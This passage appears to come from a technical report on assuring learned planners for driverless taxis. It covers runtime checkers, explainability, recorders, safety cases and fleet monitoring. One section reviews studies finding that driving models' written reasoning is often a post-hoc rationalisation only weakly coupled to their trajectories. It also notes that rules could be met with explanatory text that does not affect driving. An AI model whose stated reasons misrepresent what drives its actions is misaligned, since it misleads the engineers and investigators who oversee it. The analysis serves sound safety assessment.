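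End-to-end systems are also harder to check because they may not output a list of objects that a checker could use. *AutoAgent0* avoids this problem by giving the checker its own perception. If the model outputs steering commands instead of a trajectory, the checker also has to predict the resulting path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a different solution, a learned model that also outputs objects and road features so that software can validate its trajectories. However, the same part of the model generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them, so an assessor should ask how often both are wrong at the same time.

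*Drive the Thoughts* checks whether a model's trajectory matches its written description of the planned manoeuvre. This can reveal cases where the written plan is to wait but the trajectory pulls out. If the model has failed to detect an oncoming car, though, the description and the trajectory may agree and both be wrong.

### How strict the checker should be

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors build such systems. But the *AutoAgent0* results support the argument, because a checker with fixed rules prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions.

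The checker also made the vehicle slightly less likely to complete its route, and other safeguards reduced that likelihood by more. On a subset of 160 routes, the model alone succeeded on 63.8%. Braking according to the safe-distance formula reduced this to 55.6%, and slowing down whenever the model was uncertain reduced it to 46.3%. In one example, a system that could only adjust the vehicle's speed braked for an obstacle and stayed stopped until time ran out. The exact ranking is uncertain because the team adapted the other methods itself and drove each route only once.

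Recovery manoeuvres such as driving round an obstacle solved much of the stalling problem, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route because the vehicle moved when it would otherwise have stayed still. A language model also took several seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is acceptable for a stationary taxi but not for one about to meet an oncoming car.

A strict checker can also prevent the planner from using what it has learned. If the checker's engineers assume that any oncoming driver may be doing 70 km/h, the distance required for the pass rises from 230 to about 275 metres. The planner may have learned to recognise when a driver is slowing down to turn off, but the checker ignores this, so the taxi waits.

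A strict checker usually makes sense for overtaking a cyclist, because the taxi loses a few seconds and the fallback is safe. Strictness is harder to justify when the fallback is itself dangerous. For example, a checker that never lets the taxi cross a solid line could block a swerve that would save a fallen scooter rider. The checker should compare the risk of swerving with the risk of braking in the lane, which requires the same uncertain estimates of harm that the planner uses.

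## Explaining and recording the planner's decisions

When a rule-based checker rejects a pass, engineers can read in its log which rule the pass would have broken, but a learned planner leaves no similar record of why it proposed the pass. Transparency, which the EU guidelines list as a requirement, covers three needs that call for different evidence.

Passengers and other road users need to understand what the taxi is about to do. An indicator and an early move to the left may be enough for the cyclist. The passenger may want a short message such as "Waiting for an oncoming car". Researchers could test this understanding by stopping a recording partway through the approach, asking people what the taxi will do next and counting the correct answers.

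Engineers need to find the cause of a fault. Suppose the taxi pulled out when an oncoming car was 120 metres away. The perception system may have failed to detect the car, the prediction system may have predicted that it would turn off, or the planner may have produced the wrong decision from correct information. An explanation is good enough for engineers if correcting the cause it identifies fixes the fault.

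After a collision, investigators need to establish where everyone was, what the taxi had detected, which trajectory it had planned and which software version was running. Their findings may go against the manufacturer, so they need a record they can check without relying on the manufacturer's account.

A signal designed for one need may meet it only partly, and may do little for others. In October 2026 Japan proposed requirements for a lamp that marks a vehicle as driving itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs. About 70% of people surveyed in four countries wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a vehicle was driving itself. The lamp would show a cyclist that the vehicle behind is driving itself, but not what it is about to do. It would also go dark on whichever side the indicator is flashing, so when the vehicle overtakes, only the indicator would show what it is about to do.

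### Routes to an explanation

The 2024 review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* sorts 84 publications into five groups and distinguishes several properties that people often confuse. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for an experienced user to follow how the input causes the output. It is explainable if it adds an explanation to its output, though that explanation may not reflect the real cause. A decision is justifiable if somebody can show that it was good, even without showing how the system reached it. A system is traceable if an outside auditor can follow the whole chain of causes. According to the review, no system that relies on a black box is traceable.

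| Route | What it could mean for the taxi | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | A decision tree chooses between following and passing, and engineers can read every branch | Experts have to define the manoeuvres and features by hand |
| Surrogate model | Engineers train a small decision tree to imitate the learned planner, then read the tree | The tree may differ from the planner in exactly the cases where the planner fails |
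| Interpretable monitor | A simple model checks each proposed pass and names the limit it would break | It explains the rejection, not the proposal |
| Auxiliary explanation | The planner also outputs a heat map of the image regions that influenced it | The map can look plausible and be wrong |
| Interpretable validation | In simulation, readable rules make the cyclist behave in ways that expose failures | It works only before the taxi goes into service |

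Engineers often explain a single decision with Shapley values, which divide the change in the planner's output among its inputs. Suppose the planner's probability of waiting is 10% when it has no information about the oncoming car or a parked van, 70% with the car alone, 30% with the van alone and 95% with both. Adding the car raises the probability by 60 points without the van and 65 with it, so the car's Shapley value is the average, 62.5 points. The van's is 22.5, and the two add up to the total increase of 85 points.

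The arithmetic is exact, but the review warns that common software for such values can give results that disagree with those of similar methods. It also warns against treating an input's importance as causation, since engineers can often change an "important" input without changing the output.

A counterfactual explanation addresses causes more directly. Engineers rerun the situation in a simulator, once without the oncoming car and once without the van. If the taxi passes in only one case, they know which of the two made it wait. One method in the review, CEMA, simulates such alternatives and turns the result into a sentence. In a study with more than 200 participants, its developers compared these sentences with explanations written by people.

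Few other developers have studied how users respond to their methods. Only three of the papers on interpretable design included a user study, and none of the papers on monitors did, so there is little evidence that these methods help passengers or investigators.

AIthena tried to combine several of these ideas. Its *Trustworthy and Human understandable Decision-making* describes a use case, led by RWTH Aachen University, that joins learned decisions with traffic rules stored in a detailed map. The vehicle shows its decision to the occupants, before carrying it out where possible. AIthena also plans to explain decisions while they are being carried out and afterwards. In the taxi, the map could supply the message "No overtaking: solid line".

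The project's descriptions of the use case give aims and methods but no results, either for the driving or for how well occupants understood it. In this design, a stored rule can justify waiting at a solid line, but where the law allows both waiting and passing, the map contains no reason for the learned part's choice.

### Does the written reason steer the car?

Some planners built on language models write a reason before they output a trajectory. Anyone can read this text, but the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that it may be a coherent rationalisation with no causal link to the driving.

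Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 samples from real recordings and left out different information each time. Leaving out the written reasoning hardly changed the planning scores, but leaving out the text describing the vehicle's motion and route lowered them sharply. A model given only this text, with no images or reasoning, planned at least as well as one given everything. Further training by reinforcement learning did not restore the link between reasoning and planning.

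How the team produced its training examples may be part of the cause. GPT-4.1 was given the human driver's actual trajectory and wrote an explanation for it, so the examples were themselves written after the fact. Comparing separately trained models also shows only whether reasoning helps training, not whether a finished model uses the reasoning it writes.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four finished models by editing their text. The test has four steps:

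1. The model writes its reasoning and outputs a trajectory.
2. The researchers change the meaning of the reasoning, for instance from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", and let the model compute a new trajectory from the same images.
3. They do the same with a paraphrase, which changes the words but not the meaning.
4. They subtract the shift that the paraphrase caused from the shift that the changed meaning caused.

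In symbols, the effect of an edit T is

Δ = d(T) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the distance between the new trajectory and the original one. Suppose reversing the taxi's reason moves its trajectory by 0.4 metres, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3. The meaning then accounts for 0.1 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the trajectory by 5 metres, the effect of the meaning is 2% of the effect of the images.

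These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Manalu and colleagues found across models and benchmarks, where changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result for two models. It inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and the trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either images or its own recent motion.

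Weak coupling between the text and the trajectory is not in itself a driving fault, because a planner that ignores a false reason may be driving well. If a passenger says the road is clear but the driver can see a car coming, a careful driver stays behind the cyclist. The text could also be an accurate report without influencing the trajectory, if the same evidence produced both.

To test this, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that the model had named as its reason, and ran the model again. If the taxi is waiting because of the oncoming car, erasing the car should change both the text and the trajectory. If only the text changes, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, though there might also be a second good reason for the taxi to wait, such as a solid line. The researchers conclude from both kinds of test that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the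 driving.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may fail to brake. The network may lack information about the hazard, or the information may be present without affecting the trajectory. The distinction matters for repairs because training on more examples of cyclists might supply missing information, but would not necessarily make the planner use information it already has.

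Engineers can still use the planner's written reasons as clues to what to test. But an investigator who accepts a written reason as the cause of a crash risks blaming the wrong part of the system. Comparing the text with the trajectory does not remove this risk, because the two can agree even when neither depends on the other.

### What the UN recorder stores

Investigators will rely mainly on recorded data. UN News reports that the UN rules require every automated vehicle to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Chen and Hynd (2025) compare it to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the British transport ministry. They point out that cars' existing event recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Hitting a cyclist barely changes the taxi's speed, so such a recorder might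 store nothing.

The new system keeps two kinds of data, according to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*. It stores time-stamped events, such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the ODD and starting a fallback. It also stores continuous motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision. An April 2026 correction to the draft regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires these continuous data to include camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The responsible UN group approved definitions for detected objects in February, according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A list of detected objects would help an investigator tell whether perception missed a car or the planner disregarded it.

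Seven seconds of images before a collision can be too little to show why the planner chose to overtake. Suppose the taxi is following the cyclist at 15 km/h, 11.5 metres behind, and pulls out, accelerating at 1 m/s². To return to its lane 15 metres ahead of the cyclist, it has to gain 32.5 metres on the cyclist, which takes 8.1 seconds. If it hits an oncoming car at the end of the pass, the images begin about a second after it pulled out and don't show the situation in which the planner made its decision. Passing the cyclist at a distance of 80 centimetres without contact might not trigger a recording at all.

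Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires that recorded data be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored on the vehicle or elsewhere. Sidley notes that the draft GTR also requires that the data be protected against manipulation and that the manufacturer provide information on how to interpret them. Investigators will therefore still depend on the manufacturer to some extent.

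The listed data do not include the network's internal computation, such as the activations of its neurons, the probabilities it gave to passing and waiting, or the trajectories it considered and dropped. Storing every activation would hardly help, since nobody could interpret them. It would be more useful to store the planner's exact inputs, its software version and any random numbers it used, so that engineers could run the decision again.

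Recording a modular planner's inputs takes little space. Fifty objects with ten numbers each, at 4 bytes per number and ten cycles a second, come to 20 kilobytes per second, or 280 kilobytes for 14 seconds. An end-to-end system with eight 2-megapixel cameras produces about 6.7 gigabytes of raw images in the same time. Compression would reduce that, but it would also change the input slightly, so a rerun might give a different trajectory. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns that excessive data retention would needlessly raise storage costs. This objection has some merit for raw video but very little for object lists.

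### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

In October 2026, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems separately because of its concerns about visibility, reproducibility and root causes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan also sees advantages in these systems, including flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps.

Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to turn into a requirement, because the manufacturer can rerun a recorded decision and check whether the planner produces the same trajectory. Some planners start each trajectory from random noise, so their records must include that noise.

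However, a successful rerun shows only that the taxi would pull out again, not why. With a modular system, engineers can delete the oncoming car from the object list and check whether the taxi still pulls out, but with an end-to-end system they have to erase the car convincingly from every image. Manalu and colleagues prepared 3,246 image masks for 425 objects and corrected them by hand where necessary. This is feasible for one crash investigation but slow for thousands of incidents.

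Visibility is the hardest to define, and a poorly worded requirement could do harm. If the rules only required the system to output reasons for its decisions, a manufacturer could comply by adding text that doesn't affect the driving.

The UN group that would take up Japan's proposal has draft terms of reference calling for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals. Rules about one kind of architecture would be hard to reconcile with those terms. The group could avoid the conflict by requiring every ADS, whatever its design, to be able to reproduce its recorded decisions. The group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

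### Is good behaviour enough?

Testing can show how often the taxi fails in the conditions of the test without an explanation of the planner's decisions, just as a driving examiner can assess people without knowing how they think. Thirty thousand representative passes without a failure support the same bound on the failure rate whether or not anybody understands the network.

The comparison with people does not hold outside the tested conditions. An examiner can assume that someone who gives way to an adult cyclist will also recognise a child on a bicycle. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, report that experts at a workshop of the European Commission's research centre saw no such guarantee for machines, which can have difficulty in very different situations from human drivers. The report also says that no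 scientifically sound method yet existed for auditing the decisions AI makes while driving.

Kriston and colleagues see a specific use for explanation in checking that a vehicle passed a difficult test because it recognised the situation and not because of an artificial feature of the test. For example, the taxi might wait behind a dummy cyclist on a track because the network has learned to recognise the platform under the dummy. Every run would succeed, but the result would be no evidence of how the taxi would behave on real streets. Engineers can detect this by hiding the platform and repeating the test.

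But hiding the platform is itself a test of behaviour. To support a claim about situations that have not been tested, assessors need to know what causes the planner's decisions, and controlled changes to the input are better evidence of this than the planner's own account. An explanation that nobody has tested in this way should not count as evidence in the safety argument.

A cyclist injured by the taxi also deserves an explanation, however good the statistics are. The explanation does not have to describe the network. A record showing that the taxi left 1.1 metres where the law requires 1.5 is enough to show that the pass was unjustified, even if the engineers never find out why the planner chose it.

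### Oversight when nobody is driving

The EU guidelines also call for human oversight, which in a driverless taxi has to come from somewhere other than the driver's seat. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides remote support into four categories:

- Remote driving: a person elsewhere performs the driving task. The EU's 2022 regulation does not allow this for the taxi.
- Remote assistance: a person supplies information while the ADS continues to drive.
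- Remote fleet management: a person observes the vehicles without taking part in the driving.
- Remote termination: a person disables an ADS feature, which stays off until somebody lifts the order.

None of the three permitted forms of remote assistance can correct a pass that has gone wrong. If a remote assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene, a taxi driving at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before the assistant can respond, and the shortest pass calculated earlier lasts only 3.7 seconds. Listing a remote assistant as a safeguard against bad overtaking would therefore be misleading.

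Remote assistance works when the taxi can wait. A taxi stopped behind a broken-down van, for example, can request permission to cross the solid line. The remote assistant should see the camera images and the planned trajectory as well as the written request, since the text may not match what the taxi is about to do.

People can exercise more control before and after the journey. Engineers and authorities decide in advance which streets the taxi may overtake on, and the passenger can ask it to stay behind the cyclist. If several cyclists report close passes on the same street, an authorised person can switch off overtaking for the whole fleet that afternoon and keep it off until the engineers find the cause.

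## Assembling the safety case and judging it

A behaviour specification, a training dataset, 30,000 simulated passes and a runtime checker usually come from different teams, and none of them alone shows that the taxi should be allowed to overtake cyclists. The safety case joins them into one argument that people outside the company can follow and challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the idea to general-purpose AI models, says that a safety case has to explain why the evidence is enough, unlike a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice. The paper also notes the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, since an adequate one is very difficult to write and review.

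### Claims, arguments and evidence

Two notations for safety cases are common. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is factual material such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that links them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows the same logic as a diagram of goals, subgoals, strategies and evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute, so engineers break it down until they reach claims that evidence can settle. A claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption.

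Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a notation shows how an argument is structured but gives little help in judging the evidence. Engineers sometimes draw the diagram only afterwards, to document decisions they have already made. The framework builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that allows five kinds of step in an argument:

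- Concretion makes a vague claim specific. "Without unreasonable risk" becomes a maximum rate of close passes.
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. A simulated gap of at least 1.71 metres stands in for a real gap of at least 1.5.
- Decomposition splits a claim into subclaims, for example about perception, planning and control.
- Calculation derives a number. From 30,000 clean passes, engineers infer a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.
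- Evidence incorporation attaches a document, such as a track report, to the claim it supports.

A side claim justifies the step itself. For the substitution, this claim is that the simulator is as accurate on the town's streets as it was on the track. An assessor can accept both the simulation and track results and still reject the step between them.

### The argument for overtaking a cyclist

Suppose the top claim is that version 4.2 of the taxi's software overtakes cyclists without unreasonable risk, by day and in dry weather, on streets in the operating area with one lane in each direction. The manufacturer makes this specific by claiming that the taxi breaks the rules on clearance and oncoming traffic in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes. Collisions need a separate, much stricter claim. The table shows four subclaims with illustrative evidence.

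| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the overtaking rules are correct and complete | Comparison with section 5 of the road traffic regulations, hazard analysis, lawyers' review, list of omitted provisions | Engineers have foreseen everything cyclists do that calls for a rule |
| Data: the training data cover the situations in which the taxi will overtake | Counts for the 300 combinations, accuracy of the measured gaps, log of changes to the data | Staged and simulated handcycles move like real ones |
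| Tests: version 4.2 breaks the rules in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes | 30,000 clean simulated passes in realistic proportions, 40 track passes to check the simulator | The simulator is as accurate for narrow lanes as for the track's 3.5-metre lane |
| Runtime limits: the checker stops dangerous passes that the planner proposes | Verification of the checker's rules, its error rate over whole encounters, tests of the fallback | Perception never hides the same oncoming car from the planner and the checker |

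Only the tests show directly how this version drives. Good data make it more plausible that the planner also handles situations between the tested ones, but they cannot outweigh a failed test. The assumption about perception is the most dangerous of the four because its failure can undermine two subclaims. If the simulator gives the planner a complete list of vehicles, the tests will never include a car that perception misses, and the checker will not catch such a miss on the road.

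The top claim covers only risk. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the key claims of an assurance case also address ethical principles such as those of the EU expert group. The taxi's case would then also need a top-level claim that close passes are no more frequent for handcycles than for other bicycles.

### Recording why a claim might be false

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a recorded pass with a gap of 1.43 metres. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the test vehicle had better brakes than the taxis in service, its results would be weak evidence about the taxis.

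The purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe. The people who write a safety case normally want the vehicle approved. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), therefore makes the defeaters and how they were handled part of the case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes actively searching for defeaters using counterclaims and even whole counter-cases. The taxi's manufacturer could pay a second team to argue that version 4.2 is unsafe.

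According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers can defeat a defeater in turn, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt.

| Defeater | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Nobody has checked the simulator for lanes narrower than 3.5 metres | Defeat it: track passes in a 3-metre lane show the same error as before |
| The planner and the checker could miss the same oncoming car | Mitigate it: give the checker its own detector and measure how often both miss a car |
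| The taxi will meet kinds of cyclist that nobody listed | Accept it: a named manager signs for the doubt and states what evidence would reopen it |

Accepting a doubt as minor is easy to abuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a doubt about whether monitoring detects every new cyberattack within a day. As an exercise, the paper assumes the remaining doubt is minor and then ignores it when weighing the evidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby allow. In a real case, the result depends on who may judge a doubt minor, and that should not be the person who wants the system released.

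Chen and colleagues, six from the University of Warwick and one from the automated-driving company Wayve, tried to make such safety cases complete. Their framework divides a vehicle's life into 15 stages and examines the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment at each stage. It requires one claim about each of these five factors and another about how well that factor has been measured, which makes at least 150 subcases across all stages. They applied the framework to Wayve's end-to-end system and published three parts of the result.

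The evidence in those parts is mostly about process, such as test managers' CVs, checked for suitable qualifications, and documented methods, checked by audit. It may show that the organisation is competent, but none of it measures how the vehicle drives. The framework also replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", and adds a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For an end-to-end system this is perhaps the hardest claim in the case, and the evidence listed for the behaviour requirements is a review report. The published worksheets have columns for claims, evidence and measurement but none for defeaters. Chen and colleagues call their own qualitative measures insufficient for complex evidence.

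*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) starts with the evidence and works upwards to assess the support for each claim. Procedural support is one of the two domains it assesses.

### How Waymo builds its case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach to the safety case for its driverless taxi service. The case covers the whole service, including dispatching, roadside help and remote assistance. Waymo distinguishes three layers of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from its driving, such as getting too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from everything around the driving, such as a malicious person getting into the car.

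For behavioural hazards, Waymo classifies each acceptance criterion by five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the vehicle starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

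This helps to reveal gaps. Waymo's collision avoidance tests, for instance, cover conflicts that another road user starts while the system is working normally. If the taxi's manufacturer had only tests of that kind, its safety case would not cover passes in which the taxi itself drifts towards a cyclist who is holding a steady course. Waymo wants criteria for both events and rates, because a good overall rate can hide poor driving in a particular scenario.

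Waymo then carries out a "case credibility assessment". From the top down, it examines whether each criterion and target is reasonable and whether together they are sufficient. From the bottom up, it examines how rigorous each method is and how much it covers. Audits check that the company follows its own processes. Before a release, a readiness review compares the results with the targets, and a missed target delays approval. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria for this decision because, in Waymo's view, no single metric is enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, proposes criteria for such reviews that other developers could use.

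Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", so outsiders can study the method but not the safety case itself, including its targets, its results and the doubts that Waymo accepted. They hope that publishing the approach will reduce concerns about confirmation bias, but it can do so only partly, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company later relaxed its targets unless it published them before testing.

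### What Regulation No. 185 requires

Sidley describes the safety case as the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. Under both the draft GTR and Regulation No. 185, the case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large car makers in the United States, told the road safety agency NHTSA that the draft GTR requires the manufacturer to describe the system and its safety concept, set out claims, arguments and evidence, and obtain an independent review. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority assesses the case before granting approval.

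The assessor checks that the tests are suitable as evidence, particularly in their "coverage, consistency, and relevance", according to paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.5 as Foretellix quotes it. Confirmatory tests can follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a European Commission paper of April 2026, the scenarios for these tests depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also draw on the claims, and may test in simulation if the tools are capable of it. For the taxi, the assessor could test the claim about handcycles by using a handcycle in a narrow lane. Some scenarios should come from outside the manufacturer's case, such as from crash records, because scenarios taken only from the case will not reveal what it leaves out.

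The regulation's requirements do not always match its assessment provisions. For the October 2026 session of the drafting group, the United Kingdom compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 with the assessment provisions in section 8. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it found requirements without an assessment provision, assessment provisions without a requirement, and cases in which the two do not correspond directly. The British paper also gives examples of problematic differences in wording. The provisions on coverage that Foretellix quotes show how such differences can matter. Under paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), the manufacturer explains how its scenarios cover the ODD "and its boundaries", while under 8.3.1.4(g) the assessor looks for evidence from conditions at and beyond those boundaries. A manufacturer that tested the taxi up to the heaviest rain in its ODD, but no further, might meet the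 requirement and fail the assessment.

The United Kingdom asks whether to keep section 8, align it, simplify it, remove it or merge it into other sections. Removing the section would end the mismatches but leave assessors in different countries with less of a shared basis for their judgements. Aligning the texts takes more work but is better if countries are to recognise each other's approvals. In the meantime, assessors can use a guidance document of 13 November 2026, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, covers the structure of the safety case among other subjects.

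### Questions for the assessor

An assessor could work through the taxi's case in this order:

1. Which software version, vehicle and operating area does the case cover, and does every piece of evidence come from them?
2. What does "acceptable" mean as a number, and who chose it?
3. If every subclaim were true, could the top claim still be false?
4. Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?
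5. Which group of road users has the worst results?
6. Who looked for defeaters, what did they find, and how did engineers resolve each one?
7. Who accepted the remaining doubts, and for what reason?
8. Does a test that the assessor chooses and observes give the result that the case predicts?

Manufacturers are often tempted to reuse evidence from an older version, since retraining is quick and testing is slow. Suppose 30,000 clean passes come from version 4.1 and only 600 from version 4.2. By the 3/n rule, the new version's failure rate could be as high as 1 in 200, 50 times the limit. The older results count only if the manufacturer can show that retraining did not make overtaking worse.

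An undefined "acceptable" risk makes a case impossible to fail. Even a definite figure, such as 1 in 10,000 passes, needs a justification.

An average can hide a higher risk to one group. Three close passes out of 30,000 give an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, but if all three happened among the 300 passes of handcycles, the rate for handcycles is 1 in 100.

A safety case without counter-evidence suggests that nobody looked for any. Engineers who have run thousands of tests will have seen failures, so an assessor should ask for the test log and compare it with the case. The comparison can also reveal that a limit was loosened, as one was in SMIRK's safety case.

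### Who should judge the case

In February 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, sent NHTSA comments on the draft GTR. Both support safety cases, but they disagree about who should check them.

| Issue | Consumer Reports | Alliance for Automotive Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before deployment | The agency or independent experts should assess the manufacturer's claims | No approval before deployment; the agency could review documents and conduct audits |
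| Independent reviewer | Review must be more than self-attestation | Separate reviewers inside the company should be allowed |
| "Competent and careful" driver | A sound concept, but it needs objective criteria | Too vague to put into law now; use "unreasonable risk" in the meantime |
| Information | More reporting, including distance driven | Only what the assessment needs, with protection for trade secrets |

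Consumer Reports fears that a safety case nobody checks will become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. The Alliance replies that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles in advance. It also points out that the GTR has no decision deadline or appeals process. These are good reasons to design an assessment carefully, but the legal objection is about NHTSA's current powers and doesn't address whether independent assessment would make vehicles safer.

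The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's argument about competence is stronger, though it does not clearly support the Alliance's own proposal. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. But an auditor examining the same documents after deployment would need much the same expertise, and the taxis would already be overtaking cyclists by then. The Alliance also notes that the draft specifies no qualifications for independent reviewers. Judging the taxi's safety case requires knowledge of machine learning, statistics, simulation and traffic law, so it would probably take a team.

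Under Regulation No. 185, the competence of the authority that grants an approval also matters to the countries that receive it. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. One well-qualified authority can therefore save the others a great deal of work, but a mistake it makes will also affect them.

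The two organisations' positions on disclosure also affect whether engineers record defeaters. The Alliance worries that American courts could force manufacturers to hand over their safety cases, and asks for protection against internal analyses being used as admissions. Without any protection, engineers have a reason not to write down their doubts, which would weaken the case, but complete protection might leave an injured cyclist unable to prove that the manufacturer knew of the danger. A reasonable compromise is to give the assessor the full record in confidence, publish a redacted version, as the Alliance itself suggests for submissions, and let courts order disclosure after an injury.

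### Whether confidence can be a number

Researchers have long tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) combines belief theory with Bayesian networks, which carry estimates of confidence upwards from the evidence to the top claim. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, which counts defeaters, or doubts about the case. If engineers have identified ten defeaters and resolved nine, they write 9|10. But the unresolved defeater may be trivial or fatal to the case, and a team can raise the score to 49|50 by adding 40 trivial doubts and resolving them all.

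Combining probabilities can make a detailed safety case score worse than a vague one. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the taxi's four subclaims. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%, if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 80% to 95% depending on how they are related. With 150 independent subclaims at 99% each, the chance would be only 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and Assurance 2.0 leaves the thresholds to practitioners.

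Numbers are still useful for finding the weakest part of an argument. The 30,000 clean passes support the claim about close passes with 95% confidence, provided the simulator is accurate. If the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that it is, the tests justify roughly 86% confidence in the claim (0.9 × 0.95). Another million passes in the same simulator could raise this to 90% at most. To raise it further, the manufacturer has to check the simulator against more real driving.

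## Monitoring the fleet and approving changes

Most real driving takes place after release. The fleet of a hundred taxis makes 5,000 passes a day, far more than any test track allows. In-service monitoring means collecting, investigating and reporting safety-relevant events from this driving. For Chen and colleagues, a safety case has to cover three phases: requirements, testing and the time after deployment.

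### Leading and lagging indicators

A safety performance indicator is a quantity that the manufacturer tracks in service to check whether the ADS is as safe as claimed in its safety case. Lagging indicators record harm, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators record what tends to come before harm, such as near misses and risky behaviour. The table gives examples for the taxi, with illustrative limits.

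| Indicator | Type | When engineers investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists injured | Lagging | Every case |
| Passes with a gap below 1.5 m | Leading | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Passes completed with less than 2 s to spare | Leading | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Passes that the checker rejects | Leading | Twice the rate of the previous version |
| Complaints from cyclists | Leading | Three from the same street in a month |

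Leading indicators such as close passes provide evidence sooner than collisions do. At the limit in the table, the fleet would have a close pass every two days, whereas at a rate of one collision in 10 million passes, it would take five and a half years on average to see a collision.

A leading indicator is useful only if it is connected with harm. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of this, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The researchers used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored each indicator by the area under the curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Distance headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, and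 time to collision scored 0.832.

Despite these good scores, neither indicator is a reliable alarm for single events. Suppose a threshold on headway flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal approaches, and one approach in 100,000 ends in a crash. Among 100,000 approaches, the indicator would flag, on average, 0.8 crashes and about 20,000 harmless approaches. The indicator works better for comparing software versions. If the flagged share rises from 20% to 25% after an update, the count over 5,000 approaches rises from 1,000 to 1,250, far more than chance would explain.

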